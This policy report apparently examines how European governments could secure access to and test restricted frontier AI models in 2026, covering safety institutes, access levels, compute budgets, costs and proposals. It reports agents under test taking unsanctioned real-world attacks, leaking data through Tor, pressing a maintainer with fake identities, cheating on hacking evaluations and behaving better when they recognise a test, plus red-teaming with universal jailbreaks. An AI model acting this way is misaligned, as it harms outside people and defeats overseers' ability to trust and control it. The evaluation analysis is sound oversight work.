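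The news came from the US Treasury, 13 days after a White House official confirmed that the administration objected to Anthropic's longer list. By then the administration was clearly involved in deciding which foreigners got the model, and it was willing to include a close ally.

Japan's publicly known route to Mythos went through its finance ministry and the US Treasury, which complicates Grimm's argument about Europe. Grimm expects AI security institutes to be one of the shortest routes to frontier models for a government, because their staff understand the technology and deal directly with developers. Britain's evaluators got access this way. But a government that wants to protect its banks may do better to seek access through its finance minister.

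Japan received the model to strengthen its cyber defences, according to Asia News Network's *Japan given access to Anthropic’s Mythos to boost cyber defence* (2026). None of these reports mentions the Japan AI Safety Institute (J-AISI) as a recipient. J-AISI's *National Status Report on AI Safety in Japan 2025* (2026), published a week before Mythos Preview came out, lists organising evaluation methods and guides among the institute's main activities. It is unclear what budget and technical staff J-AISI has, or whether it has since tested a restricted model.

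### South Korea, Singapore, Canada, Australia and India

Wählisch counts all five of these countries as having an AI safety institute. The institutes' public work is mostly about methods. Singapore's institute has written about how to test a whole AI system, such as a bank's customer-service agent, rather than the model inside it. Canada's has written about what evaluators should publish.

It is unclear which of the five have agreements with US developers like those that gave AISI early access, or which of their authorities received a Mythos model. Anthropic's total of more than 15 countries could include all five, but it does not show which countries are included. South Korea apparently had at least one recipient, the telecommunications company that lost its access after US officials suspected it of ties to China. A company can therefore lose access for reasons unrelated to how well its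 government tests AI.

### The international network

Most of these institutes cooperate through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. It began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. Digital Watch's *Global network strengthens AI measurement and evaluation* reports that the members changed the name around the time of a meeting in San Diego and that Britain became coordinator. The new name fits the network's work, since it tries to make tests comparable and does not decide whether a model is safe.

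The ten members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the UK and the US. France has its own seat, while Germany and Spain are represented only through the EU. India is not a member. In a late-2025 report, CFG criticised Germany for staying out of key international forums on AI safety, and the new institute could correct that.

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science met in Seoul in July 2026 and completed its first guide to good practice, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). According to the UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the guide covers choosing a test that fits the question, keeping settings and scoring the same so that results can be compared, and logging what happened. It also covers elicitation, or working to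 get a model's best performance. An evaluator who does this badly may report that a model can't do something that it could do if prompted the right way.

#### What the joint tests involved

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' pilot test, in November 2024, shows both the value and the limits of this work. Members tested a single model, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which anyone could already download. They documented their methods to see how small differences affected the results, and ran the model on two testing platforms, Moonshot and Inspect. They then corrected the code and analysed the results together. The network's published lessons concern how to run such a test, and it did not present them as a judgement on the model.

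Singapore, Japan and the UK led the second exercise, in February 2025, which examined how well models follow safety rules in different languages. Australia relied partly on researchers from Data61, a unit of its national science agency, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025).

The third joint testing exercise, led by the same three countries, was closest to the questions that Mythos raised. It tested agents for leaks of sensitive information, fraud and hacking (Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains*, 2025). The EU's AI Office was one of three members that ran the hacking tests (European Commission, *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise*, 2025), so it has a little more practical experience than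 its critics sometimes suggest.

The AI Security Institute's list of participants in this third test includes every member of the network except the US. The list may be incomplete, but Australia's list for the second test also omits the US. If American officials did not take part, the other members were practising without the government that can most easily get them an unreleased American model.

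#### Can pooled work replace access?

The network can't replace access to a model like Mythos. It published its third exercise in July 2025, nine months before Mythos Preview, so none of the three could have included a model of that class. Membership also gives a country no right to access a model. AISI coordinates the network, but it still had to wait for new models when the White House asked companies to hold them back from it.

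Pooling is also slow. The network took about eight months to run its first three exercises and spent much of that time agreeing on methods. A developer may replace a model sooner than that. A common guide could now help members work faster, but ten governments would still have to agree on a plan before testing.

Its main benefit comes afterwards, when Japan and France can each check how good their own testers are by running a hacking test the same way as AISI and comparing results for a public model. That is useful preparation for a small institute that hopes a developer will one day trust it with an unreleased model.

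### Specialise, share or rely on AISI?

For a small country, relying on AISI is the cheapest choice, and it worked fairly well in April 2026, when AISI published its Mythos results. But all the governments that do this depend on the same few agreements between British officials and American companies, and they would all lose their information if those agreements failed. Pralle and colleagues make much the same point about Germany, which for now depends heavily on what foreign institutes are willing to share.

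Sharing more would help, but Canada's institute argues that evaluators should withhold dangerous details, such as successful jailbreaks and test questions about biological weapons, while being open about their aims and methods. Publishing those details could help an attacker, and developers might train their models on the questions, which would make the test unreliable. However, another government's testers would probably find the withheld details the most useful part. Institutes could exchange them in confidence if their agreements with developers allow it.

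INESIA's advice to evaluators with little money supports specialising. It recommends first asking what decision a test is meant to inform and which results would change it, then running a quick, light test and going deeper only if the first results justify it. By that standard, a small institute has little reason to repeat AISI's hacking tests on a weaker network.

A national institute could usefully test safeguards in its country's own language instead. AISI is unlikely to check thoroughly whether a model that refuses a dangerous request in English also refuses it in Korean or Swahili. This work needs no privileged access, because the safeguards that matter are those on the public version. Singapore's interest in whole systems suggests a similar role, since a national institute can examine how its country's banks and hospitals have set up a model already on sale.

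Safety is another reason for small institutes to limit what they attempt. In July, an agent that AISI was testing tried to slip malicious code into a real open-source project and created fake identities to press a maintainer to accept it. Wählisch writes that AISI had deliberately given the agent internet access and was not watching it live. If the most experienced public tester can make that mistake, an institute with a dozen staff should probably keep its agents off the internet.

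The argument for specialising is weaker for Germany and Japan. Both could afford an institute of AISI's size, and a second or third full testing body would make other governments less dependent on AISI. Even an institute that leaves most testing to others needs a few people able to run tests themselves. Wählisch suggests that the German institute could help authorities challenge assessments by AI companies and foreign institutes, and doing that well requires knowing how such tests go wrong.

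In the table, "joint tests" means the network's second and third exercises.

| Country | Body | Technical staff | Legal power over developers | Known tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | AI Safety and Security Institute | No figure announced; draws on the BSI and the Bundesnetzagentur | None of its own | None published |
| France | INESIA | Unclear; draws on four organisations | Apparently none of its own | Joint tests |
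| Spain | AESIA | Unclear | Supervises AI in use; the AI Office enforces the rules on general-purpose models | Unclear |
| Japan | Japan AI Safety Institute | Unclear | Unclear | Helped lead the joint tests |
| South Korea | National AI safety institute | Unclear | Unclear | Joint tests |
| Singapore | Singapore AI Safety Institute | Unclear | Unclear | Helped lead the joint tests |
| Canada | Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute | Unclear | Unclear | Joint tests |
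| Australia | National AI safety institute | Unclear; used Data61 researchers for the second joint test | Unclear | Joint tests |
| India | National AI safety institute | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear; not a member of the network |

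## What an independent test needs: access, computing power, staff and secure facilities

If a developer offered Germany's new institute an unreleased model, the staff would have to decide which version to test, how much computing power to use on each task, who should run the tests and where to run them safely. Each choice affects how dangerous the model appears.

### Levels of access

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes black-box, grey-box and white-box access. Black-box access lets an evaluator send the model requests and read its answers. Grey-box access adds some internal signals and permission to train the model further on the evaluator's own examples. White-box access lets the evaluator inspect and change the model's internal calculations.

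Black-box access can mean anything from the commercial product to a special version that never refuses requests, so the table sorts access by what the evaluator can use.

| What the evaluator can use | Question it helps to answer | What the evaluator can miss |
|---|---|---|
| The public version | Can an ordinary user get dangerous help? | What the model could do without its safeguards |
| A version with safeguards reduced | What could the model do for someone who got past the safeguards? | Abilities that the evaluator's prompts fail to bring out |
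| The model's written reasoning and the developer's monitoring signals | Did the model fail, refuse or hold back? Would the developer notice an attack? | Reasoning that the model does not write down |
| The model's internal parameters and calculations | Does the model have abilities or habits that no prompt has revealed? | How people would use the model in practice |

Developers also limit how many requests a customer can send to the public version, perhaps to fewer than a statistically sound result needs.

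Testers need the version with reduced safeguards to answer most questions about a model's hacking ability. The model's written reasoning then helps them see why it failed a task. It may well be able to do the task if it stopped because the request looked criminal, but probably can't if it kept guessing the same wrong password.

Grey-box access can save time. An evaluator who sees the probability the model gives to each possible next word doesn't have to ask the same question hundreds of times to learn how often the model would answer dangerously. But those probabilities can reveal the model's size and design, which developers want to keep secret.

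White-box access matters most for finding hidden behaviour, such as a backdoor that stays dormant until a particular phrase triggers it. Charnock and colleagues think a black-box tester would struggle to find such a backdoor even with full documentation. When they wrote in January 2026, however, no outside evaluator had tried white-box methods on a closed commercial model, and the evidence for these methods came from open models. The EU's July regulation lets the Commission demand a model's weights, which gives the AI Office a legal right to white-box access, but outsiders have little practice using it.

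Evaluators also need information from the developer, including its standing instructions to the model, the dangerous topics in the training data and the results of the company's own tests. Companies sometimes share very little of this. For instance, OpenAI told METR that METR's findings did not contradict the company's internal results. That is somewhat reassuring, but METR could have learned much more from the results themselves.

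### AISI's work on ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5

Between May and August 2025, AISI had unusually deep access to two OpenAI products, GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent, which carries out tasks on the web. Its testers were looking for ways round the safeguards against biological misuse. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), they received:

- versions of the models with some guardrails removed
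- unreleased prototypes of the safeguards
- OpenAI's internal policy on biological misuse
- the written reasoning of the models that monitor users for misuse

OpenAI also switched off individual protections so that the testers could attack the others separately. The two teams met about once a week, and AISI sent more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. Some described universal jailbreaks, and others described gaps through which harmful text could pass without triggering moderation. OpenAI strengthened the system after each round, and AISI attacked it again.

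OpenAI stopped its system from banning the AISI testers' accounts, an advantage no criminal would have. By the end of the testing, developing a universal jailbreak set off so many warnings that OpenAI would probably have caught and banned a real attacker before they finished one. Turning off the bans helped AISI find faults quickly, but an estimate of the risk to the public should include their effect. These details come from OpenAI, which had reason to present the work as a success, though it reports that AISI also judged the safeguards substantially stronger afterwards.

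An evaluator can do some valuable work on a product after its release. CAISI had early access to ChatGPT Agent but carried out its attack on the released version, where it found two previously unknown flaws. They at first looked useless to an attacker, but CAISI combined them with a trick for hijacking the agent, and the resulting attack worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

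### Why the computing budget changes the result

AI models read and write text in short pieces called tokens. Evaluators normally limit how many tokens a model may use on each attempt, and a model that reaches the limit before finishing fails that attempt. AISI's briefing *More compute, more capability* examines how much this limit matters. MLex covered the briefing on 3 July in *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026).

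AISI recorded how each model's success changed as its token budget grew, instead of scoring it once at a fixed limit. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) describes the hacking tests. Ten models, released between April 2025 and April 2026, each made five attempts at 71 capture-the-flag tasks, with up to 50 million tokens per attempt. The testers told a model only whether it had succeeded.

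About 8 per cent of the tasks needed more than 10 million tokens. No model completed The Last Ones, AISI's simulated company network, with a budget below 30 million tokens.

AISI measures a model's reliability at hacking by the length of task, in human working time, that it completes 80 per cent of the time. One recent model managed tasks of about 40 minutes with 2.5 million tokens per task, and about four hours with 50 million. A bank supervisor who tested it with only 2.5 million tokens would wrongly conclude that it couldn't reliably carry out a piece of hacking that takes a skilled person two hours.

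A criminal could easily afford 50 million tokens per attempt. In *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a joint study by AISI and the security company Irregular, AISI's attempts with that limit cost about $10 on average and always less than $60. In the study's illustration, a model's success rate rises from 5 per cent with 2 million tokens to 30 per cent with 50 million. If the attempts are independent, an attacker who tries ten times has a 40 per cent chance of at least one success at the lower rate and a 97 per cent chance at the higher one.

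Testing with a low token limit also understates how quickly models are improving, because newer models make better use of extra tokens. AISI used a limit of 2.5 million tokens when it calculated that hacking ability was doubling every 4.7 months. Among models from the past year, the trend was about 60 per cent steeper at 50 million tokens. If the same correction applied to AISI's calculation, the doubling time would be roughly three months, though the two calculations cover different periods.

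A bigger budget improves results much more on some tasks than on others. McFadyen and colleagues found that nearly doubling an already large budget raised scores on a set of programming tasks by only 0.3 percentage points, and a far larger increase helped about as little on a test of medical answers. On difficult mathematics problems, ten times the usual budget raised scores by almost 12 points. AISI thinks a bigger budget helps where a model can check its own results, as a hacker can by running an exploit.

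An authority can therefore keep increasing the token budget until the score stops rising. But all ten models' scores on AISI's hacking tasks were still rising at 50 million tokens, so even those results are minimums.

### What a test series costs

Nobody seems to have published the full cost of testing a frontier model, but the costs of its parts allow a rough estimate. The table covers one version of one model and counts only the fees for running the model. The figures for general and open-ended tasks come from *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) and *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026).

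| Tests | Assumptions | Estimated fees |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow hacking tasks | 71 tasks, five attempts each, at $10 to $60 per attempt | $3,550 to $21,300 |
| A simulated company network | Ten attempts of 100 million tokens, at twice the price of a 50-million-token attempt | $200 to $1,200 |
| General skills as an agent | One run of eight public benchmarks | $800 |
| Open-ended projects, such as building an app | Five projects at $1,000 to $20,000 each | $5,000 to $100,000 |
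| Total | | $9,550 to $123,300 |

A useful series would test the public version and one with reduced safeguards, then repeat both tests when the developer supplies a later version. Those four rounds would cost about $38,000 to $493,000. Paying ten testers for a month at the salaries in the AI Office's job adverts would add $46,000 to $100,000. The whole series would cost roughly $85,000 to $600,000.

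The true cost could be well above this range. AISI's prices date from March 2026, and if a new model cost five times as much to run, the upper estimate would rise to about $2.6 million. The $800 for general skills may also be too low, since *EarlyEval* (2026) reports that a single pass through one benchmark with an expensive model cost more than $2,200. The estimate leaves out building the test networks, testing for biological and chemical risks, and running large automated attacks on safeguards like the one on which OpenAI spent 700,000 chip-hours.

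Costs will also rise as models take on longer tasks. On hacking tasks, each doubling of the budget adds about the same number of percentage points to the success rate, so each equal gain costs twice as much as the one before. AISI expects tasks that take a person a week to need billions of tokens. At the highest price in its March study, one attempt with a billion tokens would cost about $1,200, so five attempts at each of 71 such tasks would cost about $426,000.

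Even so, these sums are small beside AISI's annual funding of £66 million. Most of an institute's money has to pay for staff and equipment that are in place before a model arrives. An institute can save on fees by stopping a test once the result is precise enough, and AISI has published a free tool for this.

An authority that can't afford its own tests can at least review the company's. This is far cheaper, but the reviewers depend on the company's results. OpenAI has let outside assessors examine its methods and evidence, and says it addressed the gaps they found.

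### Staff and time

A testing team needs specialists from several fields. For the OpenAI work, AISI's team combined people who knew how to attack AI systems with biosecurity specialists, and CAISI's combined conventional hackers with experts on AI agents. An institute also needs engineers who can keep long tests running and people who can read the records, because a score alone won't show whether the model solved a task as intended. AISI gives away much of its testing software, so a new institute doesn't have to write all of its own.

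Public bodies can attract such people without matching company salaries. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credits AISI with bringing top technical talent into government for less than the private sector pays. The chance to work on unreleased models may be part of the attraction. If so, an institute that loses access to them could soon lose staff too.

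Government testers can also draw on intelligence about what hostile states and criminals are trying to do, which the AI Security Institute considers a particular strength of state evaluators. However, testers need security clearance to use classified information, and an institute is unlikely to clear a newly hired specialist in the few days a developer may allow for testing. It has to recruit and clear people in advance, which is hard to do with short contracts like those at the AI Office.

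Under the EU's Code of Practice, 20 business days is enough time for most outside evaluations. Evaluators have often received much less. AISI and Apollo Research had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, and Anthropic described AISI's testing period for Fable 5 as brief. Charnock and colleagues argue that evaluators with three weeks or less can usually find only the obvious weaknesses, because they lack time to design new tests or repeat failed ones. They also have little time to read any extra documents the company gives them.

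More time has drawbacks for both sides. The developer may have to delay a launch, and it may change the model so much during the 20 days that the evaluators test something different from what it releases. AISI and OpenAI partly avoided these problems in 2025 by testing successive versions of the safeguards over about three months, without tying their work to a single launch.

### Protecting the model and containing it

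A developer that shares an unreleased model takes a risk. A dishonest tester could use a version without safeguards to plan a real attack, and a leaked list of jailbreaks would help attackers. RUSI (2026) held workshops for 39 engineers, evaluators, security specialists and policy experts, some from frontier laboratories, to identify the risks of each kind of access and ways to reduce them.

Companies in other industries already have ways to let inspectors see confidential information. An AI developer can keep the model on its own servers, give testers temporary accounts and log their activity. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) suggests showing the most sensitive material to only some of the testers, on the developer's premises and under a strict confidentiality agreement.

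If a government tests a model on the developer's servers, the company may be able to see the test questions, which could reveal classified knowledge or help it train its next model to pass. The Commission can order a company to stop logging what the Commission's testers do, but the company then loses a way to spot misuse, so the testing authority would need good security of its own to make that acceptable.

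Containing the model is a newer problem. On 28 July 2026 AISI's security team noticed data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. AISI's *Incident Report* describes what had happened during a hacking exercise, which the institute ran 122 times across seven models. In 10 of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people or organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in 9 of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs.

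These rates are a poor guide to how the models behave elsewhere. Most of the actions came from one sustained effort by a single agent, which left accounts and instructions online that later agents found and used. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also led the agent to believe it couldn't solve the task by permitted means. But agents sometimes misbehaved even when they had everything they needed. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

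AISI had left the agents online to match what a human attacker could do, so they had not broken out of anything. It had judged this risk acceptable with earlier models and admits it was too slow to reconsider. Nobody was watching the runs live. General network monitoring raised the alarm three days after the first of these actions, and AISI then stopped every run within an hour.

The AI Security Institute (AISI) paused its riskiest hacking tests until it had restricted internet access, added live monitoring and reviewed the design of its tests. It was ready to resume most testing about two months later, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). The pause did not stop all its work, as it still tested GPT-6 Astra before the model's launch in early September. In late September, AISI reported that Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks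 on software suppliers more often than earlier OpenAI models did, this time in simulations.

Private testers have had similar trouble. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* describes models that took offensive action in the real world after they accidentally got internet access from the company's test environments. In August OpenAI began reviewing its terms for outside testers, including when they may connect a model to the internet and when they must stop a test. An institute without secure facilities may therefore find it harder to get a model to test.

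### Limits that remain even with full access

Completing an attack in a test shows that a model can do at least that much, but a failure proves less because the model may need a better prompt or a larger budget. Success in one setting also doesn't reliably carry over to another, as *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) points out.

Models may also behave better when they recognise a test. Apollo Research raised this possibility about Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had shown little deception. Tests are hard to disguise. In April 2026 the AI Security Institute put an agent in a closed environment and tried to conceal where it was. The agent still named the institute, inferred who one of its operators was and pieced together some of the institute's recent research. Good behaviour in a test is therefore weaker evidence than bad behaviour. Testers may be better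 able to tell whether a model is holding back if they can examine its internal signals, but outsiders have barely tried such white-box methods on closed models.

Cheating can distort results in the other direction. The AI Security Institute reported in July that it had found cheating in all of its evaluations of hacking ability. A model that finds the answer left in the test system gets credit for an attack it never carried out. This may show worrying resourcefulness, but it doesn't show that the model could have carried out the attack, so testers have to read the records to see how it got the answer.

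Tests are also far from measuring harm. Developers can train models to do well on a precisely defined task. Open-ended projects are closer to real work, and testers can step in when something irrelevant blocks the model, such as a check that the user is human. But these projects cost too much to repeat hundreds of times, so they show what a model can achieve but give little evidence of how often it would succeed.

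Irregular proposes dividing the cost of all attempts by the number of successes, which gives some idea of whether an attack would be worth a criminal's money. A government would still have to estimate how many criminals would try the attack and how many hospitals had not fixed the flaw. Police forces, intelligence agencies and hospitals are more likely to know that than anyone testing the model.

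AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) warns that dangers now emerge while companies are still developing their models. A pre-release test would not have covered OpenAI's internal research model, which took part in the Hugging Face break-in. Brundage and colleagues therefore want outside auditors to examine how a company uses its models internally, protects them and makes safety decisions. They also want each finding to state the conditions under which it holds, because a change to the model or the software around it can make a finding misleading within days.

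## Proposals for securing access and capacity

Outside auditors need a company's permission to examine how it uses an unreleased model, and in 2026 governments outside the US often could not get access to US models. No EU body could test Mythos Preview in April. A US order shut off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June, agents broke out of or strayed from companies' tests in July, and in September the White House was keeping new models from AISI. Each proposal below would have helped with only some of these failures.

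### EU safety teams inside the laboratories

In October 2026, Hungary published an informal discussion paper that proposed a Frontier AI Safety Team (FAST) of experts from the EU. The team would work with a company while it developed and tested a model, and would assess the risks. According to Bede (2026, *Tanács Zoltán*), it could also slow or stop development of a model it considered too risky. Zoltán Tanács, Hungary's science and technology minister, promoted the idea again on 1 December, arguing that companies' voluntary commitments were not enough. FAST was still a proposal, and nobody appears to have announced a budget or draft law for it.

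FAST would have been most useful in July, when an EU expert working at OpenAI might have noticed that the test environment was not sealed and could have told the AI Office directly about the Hugging Face break-in. The expert might also have missed the problem, since AISI's staff took three days to notice that agents they were testing had misbehaved.

FAST would not have protected access in June, because any foreigner, including a European inspector in Anthropic's San Francisco office, would have needed a licence.

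The power to stop development is also much harder to obtain than the power to observe it. The EU can restrict or recall a model on its own market, but it has no authority over a training run in California. A team that only observed and tested would be more realistic, because the Commission can already demand the same access that a company's employees have to models covered by the AI Act. Even then, placing five people at each of the three leading US developers would take 15 of the roughly 40 staff in the AI Office's safety unit.

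Anthropic has accepted part of the idea by committing to embedded outside evaluators, though Martino Lena points out that it did so only days after leaving AISI out of the tests of Mythos 5.1. She thinks Europe may have been lucky that the later decision favoured safety, and that regulators should not have to depend on a company's good faith.

The European Commission and leaders and ministers of 21 countries, including Germany, Canada, Australia and Singapore, issued a broader call on 22 September. They asked for mandatory testing before release by qualified outside experts with enough access to judge the risks. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* that they also want UN members to consider a new international body that would set standards, check compliance and convene governments when a model's abilities cross agreed thresholds.

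The US, the UK, France, Japan, India and China did not sign. The signatories could still make testing a condition of sale in their own countries, but Anthropic was not offering Mythos 5.1 there.

### A European testing facility

In an essay for CEPA, Ieva Ilves blames Europe's own choices for much of its exclusion from Mythos and proposes a secure European facility for testing frontier models. Ilves would add a classified or restricted route to the AI Act so that the facility could test a model with strategic hacking abilities without triggering broad public disclosure duties. Ilves also wants arrangements with trusted partners, including the US, the UK and Ukraine. Ilves expects that the EU will be inclined to delay enforcement of its AI rules, and argues that a delay would help only if the EU used the time to build such a facility.

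This proposal would address the problem that arose in April, when Europe had no testing body that Anthropic knew and trusted. The confidential route might change less than it seems to, because companies that sign the Code of Practice already send their Model Reports to the AI Office rather than the public. A developer may worry more about how many officials in 27 governments could read the results, so the route would have to limit that number.

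A good facility would not have been enough to secure access in September. AISI did not get Mythos 5.1 despite having secure systems, experienced testers and a British agreement with the US on testing.

*Why we have six months to regulate the AI* (2026), a commentary from the Brussels think tank CEPS, similarly argues for testing models' hacking abilities inside the AI Office, so that the office would not have to rely on what developers report about their own models. The office would then have both the testers and the legal power to demand access to a model. The Commission's planned evaluation capacity, due in 2027, would be a separate service that companies could choose to use.

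#### Would it duplicate AISI?

More testing bodies also mean more work for developers. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *European Commission announces new action plan to confront cybersecurity challenges* warns that labs might have to go through several inconsistent access and evaluation procedures, which would delay tools that defenders need.

Experts are scarce too. A European facility would recruit from the same small group of people as AISI, which hired at least two of the AI Office's staff in 2025. The Centre for Future Generations' *AI preparedness* recommends paying AI experts in government nearly as much as industry does. Higher pay could bring in new people, but some of the money would go to moving experts from one public body to another.

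Duplication is a strong objection to 27 national copies of AISI, but a weaker one to one European facility, because the events of September showed how quickly a single institute can lose its access. The EU could reduce duplication by accepting AISI's results for standard hacking tests and using its own staff for questions AISI has not asked.

The Record, a cybersecurity news site, reports that the Commission will also explore joint procurement, in which European bodies would obtain access to models together. This could spare companies separate negotiations with each of the 27 member states. It would mostly provide access for defenders. An evaluator would still need permission to attack a model's safeguards, which an ordinary licence is unlikely to give.

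### Guarantees between governments

A commercial contract lets a customer hold Anthropic to its promises, but the June order showed that it can't guarantee access, because Anthropic had to obey the Commerce Department. When members of the Dutch parliament asked whether users had lost the models through a purely American decision, with no European say or right of appeal, the government answered yes (Aerdts (2026), in *Antwoord van staatssecretaris Aerdts*).

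Alan Woodward and Andrew Rogoyski recommend that governments negotiate guarantees of access to frontier AI with each other. Their paper, summarised in the University of Surrey's *Frontier AI access is a growing national security question for the UK* (2026), also recommends that national risk registers and procurement terms cover the loss of that access. A guarantee could require notice before a cut-off, give the other government a way to object, and exempt named public evaluators such as AISI, which needed an exemption of this kind in June.

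*A Transformative AI Strategy for Europe* (2026), written by a group of experts in a personal capacity between May and September, also treats guaranteed access to frontier AI as crucial. Europe could get this access from foreign companies or by building its own models. The strategy concentrates on foreign access because a successful European project would cost so much.

A government can still set a guarantee aside when it thinks its security is at stake. Britain's testing agreement with the US did not secure it an exemption in June or protect AISI's access in September, and the G7's talks about "trusted partners" produced no scheme. A foreign government also cannot guarantee that a company will stay in business. Woodward and Rogoyski warn that some leading laboratories depend on huge investment.

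#### Running American models on European machines

Woodward and Rogoyski also want Britain to run frontier models locally, so that a foreign government could not switch them off. For national security uses, Grimm suggests that American companies could install their models on computers in Europe that have no connection to outside networks, and update them perhaps a couple of weeks after each release. Grimm cites as a precedent Trident, Britain's nuclear weapons programme, in which Britain controls the weapons but needs the US for maintenance.

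Such an arrangement would have made little difference in June. Mythos 5 was three days old, so a European cluster would probably still have been running Mythos Preview, which the order does not seem to have affected. The arrangement would be much more valuable in a cut-off that lasted a year. It would also help evaluators immediately, because they could test a model without showing the developer their questions.

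However, the US government would have to agree to more than it does now. Remote use of a model probably does not count as an export, but sending the trained parameters to Germany clearly would, so the Commerce Department would have firmer legal grounds to refuse. Each new cluster would also be another place from which a spy could steal the model.

### What Europe could trade for access

If a promise alone is too weak, Europe needs something the US would not want to lose. The AI Office first convened an expert forum on frontier AI in April, and in July it published the findings of more than 100 experts. They want the EU to assess its leverage at every level of the industry, from chips to finished products, and plan how to protect and use it. The European Commission's *AI Office publishes frontier AI expert findings on EU competitiveness* (2026) lists Europe's market size, regulatory strength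 and industrial base among its assets. The experts also suggest working with partners that face the same problem. Canada or Japan would be obvious candidates.

The Tony Blair Institute's *Europe in the Age of AI* also argues that sovereignty is about leverage and choice, and that Europe can't afford to build its own version of every technology. The hard part is deciding which assets Europe could actually use.

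#### Access to the European market

The EU could refuse to let a company sell its public model unless European evaluators could test the restricted version. The AI Act already comes close to this, since the Commission treats Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 as one model. The threat might work on a company that wants European customers. But carrying it out would cut off European users, as the June order did, and if the White House had told the company not to share the restricted model, the company would have to either defy that instruction or lose its European sales.

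Silicon Continent's *The smart second mover* proposes a milder use of the same power, which would require developers that sell in Europe to offer standard interfaces and let customers take their data elsewhere. A hospital that lost access to Fable could then move to another model more cheaply. This would limit the damage from a cut-off but would not help an authority that wanted to test Mythos.

#### Data centres

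Barczentewicz proposes in *EU’s AI Sovereignty Between Mythos and GLM 5.2* that Europe build large data centres and host American companies' computing in them. If the same machines served European and American customers, a US government that cut Europe off would risk harming Americans as well.

US officials may be less easily deterred than Barczentewicz hopes. They went ahead with the June order even though it also took both models away from American customers. But Americans lost Fable 5 for only 18 days, and the government might hesitate more over a lasting loss of computing power.

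Data centres in Europe could also help cooperatively, by giving US labs more computing power. In April, the White House objected to a longer list of Mythos users, arguing in part that Anthropic lacked the computing power to serve them without slowing the government's own work. Spare capacity in Europe would have weakened that argument.

Europe has little capacity to offer yet. The Commission's proposed Cloud and AI Development Act would limit the time taken to get the main permit for certain data centres to about twelve months. Barczentewicz objects that it would leave environmental reviews in place and create no right to a grid connection, so a project could get its permit in a year and then wait several more years for electricity. The proposal would also restrict foreign-owned suppliers for the most sensitive public work, in some cases because their home country uses export controls. Defence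 and intelligence agencies could then find it hardest to buy the best American models, even though the law is meant to make Europe more secure.

#### Chip-making equipment

The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest patterns on advanced chips. In theory this is Europe's strongest source of leverage, because every leading AI developer depends on such chips. It is also the hardest to use, because withholding the machines would slow the supply of chips to Europe's own data centres and hurt allies that had done nothing wrong. It would also take effect slowly, since chipmakers could keep using the machines they have, whereas the US cut off two models in a day.

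#### The risk of retaliation

Centre for Future Generations' *The geopolitics of AGI* accepts that ASML and the EU's market give Europe leverage in theory, but finds that geopolitical sensitivities limit its use in practice. President Trump has already threatened tariffs over a single competition fine. Threatening to withhold ASML's chip-making machines would be far more provocative, and the US could respond by cutting off the models Europe wanted. Partners may also worry that wider access would spread dangerous systems, and European threats would not ease that concern.

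The risk of retaliation is a weaker argument against hosting data centres, because American companies would benefit from the start. That risk is a good reason for the EU to offer capacity first and keep threats about market access for a serious dispute.

Woodward and Rogoyski would appeal to America's own interests. They warn that unexplained limits on AI could push allies into costly duplication, as happened with satellite navigation. The possibility that the US might deny others its GPS signal helped persuade Europe to pay for its own system, Galileo, while Russia revived GLONASS and China built BeiDou. The comparison is fair as a warning, but a frontier model can be out of date in months, unlike a satellite system, which stays useful for many years.

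### Building a European frontier model

With its own frontier model, Europe would not need another country's permission for access, at least for cyber defence. Four days after the June order, Dutch members of parliament Klos and Dassen proposed a motion arguing that access to a strategic technology must not depend on another country's unilateral decisions (*Motie van de leden Klos en Dassen*, 2026). They asked the government to work with European partners on the computing power, research and talent that a European frontier model would need. By September, France and the Netherlands wanted to "double down" on European action on both model development and access (Government of the Netherlands, *Franco-Dutch tech dialogue*, 2026).

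Training frontier models is a recurring cost, and the Centre for Future Generations' *Frontier AI Initiative* expects it to require billion-dollar budgets from 2027. The paper proposes a joint European project modelled partly on CERN, the international physics laboratory. Teams would share computing power, data and money, which the project would move to the most promising work. The members would have to agree on who owned the results.

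One successful training run would not be enough to keep up. If training compute kept growing fivefold a year, a project that took two years to match today's leading models would face competitors using about 25 times as much. The AI Office's experts think the next one to two years could decide whether Europe reaches a strong position, and they name computing infrastructure and energy as the most urgent needs. The EU's envoy for industrial AI gave the EU 12 to 18 months to catch up, according to Euronews' *EU-ipari AI-megbízott* (2026).

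Some people propose that governments support European developers by buying from them. Grimm calculates that if three large European governments together paid the French company Mistral $3 billion a year, the total would equal about 6 per cent of Anthropic's annual revenue. Yet large European governments each spend only about $5 billion a year on all their information technology. They would also get worse tools for the money. According to Grimm, Mistral's Medium 3.5 costs fourteen times as much as a small OpenAI model that outperforms it.

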